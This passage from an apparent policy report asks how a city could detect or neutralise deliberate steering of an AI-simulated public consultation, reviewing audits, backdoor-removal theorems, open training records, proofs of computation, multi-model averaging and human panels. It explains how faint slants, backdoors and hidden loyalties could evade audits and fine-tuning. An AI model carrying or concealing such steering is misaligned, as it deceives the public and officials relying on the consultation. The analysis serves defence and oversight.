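None of these experiments tested a slight slant spread over many personas. The closest they came was the policy slants in *AuditBench* and in the work of Haselhorst and colleagues, which are much coarser. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, had a language model score individual responses for the hidden behaviour to check that their training had worked. Such scoring could miss a four-point lean in a simulated public, because no single answer would look wrong.

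A rough calculation shows how much fainter such a slant could be inside the network. Just before a citizen answers, the model computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the difference between them determines the probability of a yes. For a probability *p*, the difference is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If every citizen is close to undecided, moving each from 48% to 52% changes the difference by

ln(0.52/0.48) − ln(0.48/0.52) ≈ 0.16.

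A backdoor that raises the probability of a response from 1% to 99% changes its log-odds by about 9.2, nearly sixty times as much as a slant that wins four points. Methods that have worked on backdoors may therefore miss the slant. If most citizens have firm views, the maker has to push harder to win four points, which makes the slant easier to see in the few who switch.

An auditor with an honest version of the model could probably detect even a faint slant by averaging activations over thousands of personas. Their individual differences would largely cancel out, leaving the slant they all share, much as averaging over 10,000 unrelated web texts revealed a constant trace. But with an honest version she could also just compare the votes, and without one she would have nothing to compare the average activation with.

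Looking inside the weights may be more useful against a secret loyalty. Suppose the agenda never names the company that makes the enforcement cameras, so the auditor cannot replace its name with a rival's. If she found that a feature for that company was active whenever a simulated citizen considered the charge, she could switch it off and run the debate again. A fall in support from 52% to 48% would be strong evidence that the company's interests had influenced the vote. Jiralerspong and Bricken have shown that changing features can shift a model's political answers, but nobody appears to have tried this on a simulated debate.

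### How much a finding or a clean result should count

Such evidence would justify rejecting the model, even though it would not prove that anyone had planted the lean. Llama's feature for American exceptionalism may simply reflect what Americans write. Haselhorst and colleagues likewise say of the Chinese models that comparing two versions cannot distinguish deliberate censorship from any other effect of training.

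A clean result is much weaker evidence. *AuditBench* gives an idea of how often an audit finds what is there. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. Suppose audits never raise false alarms and the city thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody steered the model. A clean result would lower that chance to about 5% if a steered model is as easy to catch as the easiest group, but only to about 8% if it is as hard to catch as the hardest. A faint slant would probably be harder to find than either, and repeated attempts with the same tools might all miss it for the same reason.

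Optimists can reply that these figures come from a young field. The probes of 2024 could only recognise a trigger that somebody had already supplied, while the methods of 2026 compare models from different makers and sometimes recover triggers without a hint. In *AuditBench*, the supporting software around a tool mattered as much as the tool itself, but Sheshadri and colleagues think this software may matter less as automated investigators become more capable. In principle, a planted behaviour must also be represented somewhere in the network, because a model's output depends entirely on its weights and its input. MacDiarmid and colleagues add that deception may almost unavoidably leave some trace inside the model, and they hope that honest and deceptive routes to the same answer will look different.

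The behaviour does have to be somewhere in the weights, but an auditor also has to recognise it. For a few special kinds of network, the proofs about random weights rule out any efficient test that does so reliably. Ordinary language models are not known to be among them, so better tools may well find most backdoors and many loyalties. A constant tilt is different because the model need not be deceiving anyone. It plays citizens who like road charges a little more than real people do, and it may represent that opinion exactly as an honestly trained model would represent the opinions of the citizens it plays. The deception is in what the maker tells the city, which the activations don't record.

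## What besides the weights would help to rule out steering or make it harmless?

A city can use some defences against steering without having to recognise it. It can try to stop a planted trigger from working, or ask for the full record of how the maker trained the model. It can also organise the consultation to give the maker few chances to use whatever it planted.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

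In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for a way to remove tampering that nobody can detect, without harming models that were already clean. They build on research from the 1980s into correcting faulty programs. The defender asks the suspect model only random questions and works out the answer she wants from its replies.

Suppose, for example, that *f* is a linear function, so *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*) for all inputs *x* and *r*. To learn *f*(*x*), the defender draws a random *r*, queries the model for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtracts the second answer from the first. She never submits *x* itself, so a trigger in *x* does not reach the model.

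Suppose the true function multiplies a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keeps the last two digits. The right answer for 12 is 84, but the maker has planted a wrong answer. The defender picks *r* = 55 at random and asks about 67 (12 + 55) and 55. The model correctly answers 69 and 85. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives −16, which becomes 84 when the count wraps around at 100. The maker cannot prepare for these questions, because each of them, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. The method fails for only two of the 100 possible values of *r*, 0 and 12, because they lead the defender to ask about 12 itself. Repeating the method with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes failure rarer.

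Plain subtraction fails when the inputs have a limited range, as the brightness of a pixel does, because the sum *x* + *r* may fall outside the range, and where it falls depends on *x*, which the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore draw two random points on a straight line through *x*, so that each point alone is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so the answers at the two points determine the answer at *x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median. This method is less precise, because small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of order *n* when the input has *n* numbers.

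The maker can still decide where the answer falls within that margin of error, and a few points may be enough. A refined method estimates the maker's bias from true examples and subtracts it. Its answers are right on average if the errors in those examples are random rather than malicious.

### The true answers need a known structure

The theorems cover true functions that are close to linear, close to a polynomial, or dominated by a few strong patterns, as shallow decision trees are. For a polynomial of degree *d* with *n* input numbers, errors can grow by a factor of order (*nd*²)^*d*, which is 160,000 for 100 numbers and degree 2, ignoring constants. The theorems also assume the inputs are spread evenly over a known range.

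Where these conditions hold, the defender is guaranteed nearly the same answers whichever model the maker supplied. She does not need the weights and only has to check, on a sample, that the model is usually accurate. The guarantee holds even if the maker chooses which input to attack, as it would to steer a particular debate, whereas the defences of Christiano and colleagues relied on a random trigger.

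Nobody knows of such a structure in what a public would conclude. Adding a random agenda to the one on road charges does not produce a third agenda that citizens could debate, and no rule derives their verdict on road charges from their verdicts on other topics. The city could not check the model's usual accuracy either, because it does not know how debates that nobody has held would turn out.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that for functions with no structure, a defender who queries the suspect model does essentially no better than someone who learns from a similar number of true examples. For the city, each true example would be the outcome of a real deliberation. Public opinion has some structure, because people's views on related issues tend to go together, but this is much weaker than an equation that holds for almost every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary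 and leave open whether real data often have suitable structure.

### Noise, further training and rewording

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered treatments that assume less about how the correct answers depend on the inputs. One is to add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the average is almost the same with or without that change, however the maker built the model.

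But a maker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that changes the input more, and can also protect it with an error-correcting code, the kind of redundancy that lets a phone read a damaged QR code. Adding even more noise might defeat these triggers, but it could make the model useless on ordinary inputs. The 2024 paper adds that a maker who targets one particular input can make the model give the wrong answer for all nearby inputs too, so averaging the answers for those inputs still gives the wrong answer.

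The defender can instead train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this may not work. A maker can turn any network into one of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives the same answers but is so redundant that changing any single weight makes no difference. Standard training adjusts each weight according to how much changing it affects the result, so it leaves this network unchanged. An auditor who tried it would at least notice that training had no effect and could reject the model for that reason.

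In more ordinary networks, further training only sometimes removes steering. It also gives whoever does the training influence over the simulated public, as Taubenfeld and colleagues showed by retraining simulated partisans.

Rewording is the nearest equivalent of noise for a text. Kalavasis and colleagues suggested correcting typos, but a city could go further and ask independent writers to reword the agenda, the briefing and the personas. A digital signature or secret phrase is unlikely to survive this. If ten writers each produce a version and one version keeps the trigger, averaging the results across all ten reduces a planted shift of four points to 0.4.

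Rewording does not help against a secret loyalty, a constant tilt, or a trigger that depends on meaning, because a faithful restatement keeps the meaning. The writers who do the rewording also gain influence, as the two summaries in the Korean reactor test showed, so the city would want writers with different views on the question.

### The training record as a source of clean references

Auditors who have only the weights have no clean model to compare the published one with. The maker can let others produce one by publishing the training data, the code, the random numbers and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Another laboratory can then follow the same recipe with its own random numbers and compare the results. If the published model puts support for the road charge at 52% and several reruns put it at about 48%, the maker probably did something outside the published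 recipe, such as training on extra data or editing the weights afterwards.

Rerunning the training cannot expose a lean that comes from the published data, because the new model learns the same lean. Somebody has to examine the data to find it, but an automated check like Lamerton and Roger's would probably overlook examples that make road charges look slightly more attractive.

Even if the data and code have not been tampered with, the maker could still plant a backdoor if it picks the random numbers. In the cosine networks, those numbers were all it had to tamper with. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive in a network whose starting weights keep changing during training, as a language model's do.

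A maker can also exploit the random numbers without any cryptography. Suppose honest training runs that differ only in their random numbers give simulated majorities with a standard deviation of two points. The maker trains 20 versions and publishes the one most favourable to road charges. On average, that version's majority will be about 3.7 points above the mean, even though every step of its training was honest. Twenty full training runs of a large model would be very expensive, but twenty repetitions of a short final stage might not be.

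The 2022 paper offers three remedies for tampered randomness:

1. The customer supplies the random numbers.
2. The maker proves that it drew them properly.
3. Several servers generate them together. For instance, each server commits to a secret number, then all of them reveal their numbers and add them up. The total, which wraps around at a fixed limit, is random as long as one server is honest.

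Each remedy also requires a proof that the maker used the public random numbers in the agreed training, and producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The more serious limit, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, is that the remedies suit a customer who specifies the training and only rents computing power. A maker hired for its expertise also chooses the data and methods, and public random numbers do not remove a lean that those choices produce.

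### Fully open models and the price of a rerun

As of 2026, some language models come with most of this record. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. From the start of training to evaluation, the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Five full reruns to see how much honest results vary would cost about $14 million. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that this kind of training takes far more computing power than academic institutions typically have.

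An auditor can also start from a published checkpoint and repeat only a later stage of training. The institute continued one stage of Olmo's training for another 21 days on 224 chips, which at the same price would cost about $226,000. A national audit office can afford such a partial rerun, but the rerun doesn't check what happened before the checkpoint.

Switzerland has a public project of this kind, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus* (2025) presents its first models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion word fragments. The project released the source code, intermediate checkpoints and scripts that reproduce the training data. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) extend this to models that also accept images and sound. They publish the datasets and the charter of principles that guided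 the models' behaviour, so the public can at least argue about a lean that follows from the charter.

The larger Apertus 1.5 model is available in four versions, one from the end of each main stage of training. An auditor could run the road-charge debate on all four, using 2,450 answers per version, or 9,800 in total. If support jumped from 48% to 52% at one stage, she would know to examine that stage's training data first. She could not tell from the jump alone whether anyone had intended it, because ordinary training also shifts simulated opinion.

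Disclosing only the last stages of training is not enough to rule out steering. *Project Greenhouse* does not count a model as fully open if its makers document their own training but started from someone else's open-weight model. A contractor could show the city every example it used to adapt such a model and still not know what the original maker had planted in it.

Fully open models are still rare, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these models are less capable than other open-weight models. The gap in ability may matter little for a simulated public, because much more capable models also failed to match real opinion in the Korean tests.

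### Proving the training instead of repeating it

A maker that wants to keep its data secret could try to use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed the declared procedure. Such a proof convinces others that a computation ran as stated without revealing its private inputs. In a review of existing systems, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found that checking a proof takes seconds at most in many systems, but producing one is slow. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving the whole training of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

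The table shows times from the two papers. They come from different hardware, so they only give an idea of scale.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over a text of 2,048 word fragments | Language model with 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
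| One step of full training | VGG-11, an older image network | About 15 minutes |
| The main operations in scoring a text of 512 word fragments | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

Proving the fine-tuning step takes roughly a thousand times as long as running it. If the same ratio held for full training, a proof for the Olmo model would cost about $2.75 billion, while repeating the training costs $2.75 million. For the foreseeable future, a city that wants assurance about the whole training should therefore ask for a recipe that others can rerun.

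Liang and colleagues describe a more modest proof, in which the maker shows only what score its weights achieve on a test. The auditor chooses a scoring rule, the maker commits to its weights, and the auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The computation the proof requires does not depend on how long the training took, but the proof does not cover how the maker trained the model. It would mostly help with secret weights, since anyone with published weights can compute the score directly. The order of the steps is useful in either case, because the maker cannot adapt its weights to texts chosen after it committed to them.

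### Fixing the model before the question

A city can easily copy that order. It first asks the maker for a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short string computed from the weights file. The string changes if any weight changes. The city draws the questions for debate only after it has the fingerprint. This prevents the maker from biasing the model on a question after learning that it will be debated, or from swapping in a different version later.

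Fixing the weights before the questions are known does not prevent steering that the maker prepared in advance. The file may already contain a general tilt, a secret loyalty, or a backdoor whose trigger the maker can supply when the agenda appears. The protection is also weak for foreseeable questions, such as road charges, which a city usually argues about for years before it consults anybody. Drawing the questions by lot from a long list would help, but a real consultation has to be about whatever the council needs to decide.

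The organiser should fix everything else at the same time as the weights: the personas, the instructions, the rule for choosing words and a public source for the run's random seeds. Otherwise it can steer the result without changing the model. If the true tendency is 48% in favour of the charge, about 15% of runs will still show a majority for it by chance. An organiser that runs the debate ten times therefore has about an 80% chance of getting at least one such run, and could publish only that one.

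### Taking the agenda out of the maker's hands

If others write the agenda, the briefing and the personas, a backdoor will not activate unless its trigger would have appeared anyway. This does not prevent constant tilts or secret loyalties, and the people who write the texts may also have a stake in the outcome.

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, address a related problem in online polls of real people. When thousands of participants submit arguments, each voter can see only a few, and the choice of which ones can sway the vote. Syed and colleagues want a published rule to make that choice using only public records of who endorsed which argument and which arguments rebut or support each other. Any participant could then recompute the selection and contest it. They compare this to the secret ballot, which people defend for reasons other than how accurately it measures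 preferences.

They tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated polls. On a scale from 0 to 1, the selected arguments' coverage of the reasons in play was only 0.035 below the best any method could have achieved. When every submission gave proper reasons, random selection achieved about the same coverage, although the rule put the informative arguments earlier. A coalition that flooded the poll with a single line of argument cut coverage from 0.81 to 0.34, or to 0.44 with a weighting designed to resist such floods.

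A city could select the arguments for its simulated citizens' briefing in the same way, so the maker would no longer decide what goes in. But the rule is designed to work regardless of wording. If the maker submitted an argument that contained a trigger and got enough people to endorse it, it would reach every agent. The city would also need to have the selected arguments reworded.

### Checking which model ran

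An organiser could publish one model and run another. With published weights, the simplest protection is for the city to run the debate itself or to have several parties repeat it. Xia and colleagues describe alternatives for cases where somebody else controls the machines:

- Chips with a protected area can certify which program ran on them. This is fast, but the city has to trust the chip's manufacturer.
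- Several providers can run the same computation and settle any disagreement by a fixed procedure, which works if at least one of them is honest.
- Fingerprints of the model's activations are cheap but provide only statistical evidence.
- A zero-knowledge proof gives the strongest assurance and takes the most computing.

Proofs are far more realistic for a debate than for training. A debate among 640 agents takes about 4,480 calls to the model. If each call fits into 2,048 word fragments, proving all of them for a 13-billion-parameter model would occupy one data-centre chip for about six weeks, or 42 chips for a day. One company claims, in a blog post without peer review, to prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 word fragments per second. At that speed, proving all the calls would take about five hours if each used 200 fragments.

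All these checks prevent anyone from swapping the model between publication and the debate. They don't remove any steering that the maker built into the published weights. Even with flawless proof that the declared model ran, that steering would still be present.

### Combining models from several makers

If a city runs the debate separately on models from five makers and averages the results, a maker that steers its model by four points moves the average by only 0.8 points. Averaging reduces the effect of a tilt, a backdoor or a loyalty, as long as the makers do not share the same aim. They might share one on rules for AI, since every developer has a stake in those rules.

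Taking the median instead of the average does not always help. Suppose the five models put support for the road charge at 30%, 41%, 48%, 60% and 75%. If the maker of the second model steers it from 41% to 45%, the median stays at 48%. But if the maker of the middle model steers it from 48% to 52%, the median moves by the full four points and the charge wins. The models in the Korean reactor test differed even more.

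Runs that use different makers' models should stay separate, because a steered agent may influence the others if they argue together. Anthis and colleagues found that the model behind a representative affected how much influence its persona had.

Models from independent makers can also share errors. The six models all erred in the same direction on five of the eight Korean policy questions. This may be partly because makers draw on much of the same public text and train their models towards similar ideals of helpfulness. Some models also share an origin. Tülu 3, for example, builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, as *Project Greenhouse* notes, so something planted in Llama could end up in both. A city should therefore ask where each model's weights came from before it treats two models as independent.

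### Comparing samples with human panels

Asking real people is the only one of these safeguards that tests whether the result is right. It works best on the debates that the city used. Suppose the city holds 20 simulated debates a year, then draws two by lot and repeats them with real citizens, using the same materials. The maker does not know which debates the city will check, so it cannot arrange for the model to behave well only in those. And if a trigger was present in a debate that the city checks, its effect is already in the recorded result. The chance that the city checks at least one steered debate is 10% if the maker steers one of the 20, and about 45% if it steers five.

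When the city checks a debate with a panel, the panel can expose any form of steering that shifts the result enough. The city would need about 1,225 people to distinguish 52% from 48% with an 80% chance of success, even if their answers were independent and the simulated share were known exactly. Deliberative polls usually involve a few hundred people, and according to Syed and colleagues each participant costs about as much as a guest at a small conference. A panel of 300 reliably detects only shifts of about eight points or more.

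Unintentional error is likely to show up long before a planted shift does. The models in the Korean policy test missed real opinion by 23 to 31 points on average, so a panel of 300 would often find a gap too large for the city to accept the simulated result, whether or not anyone had steered it.
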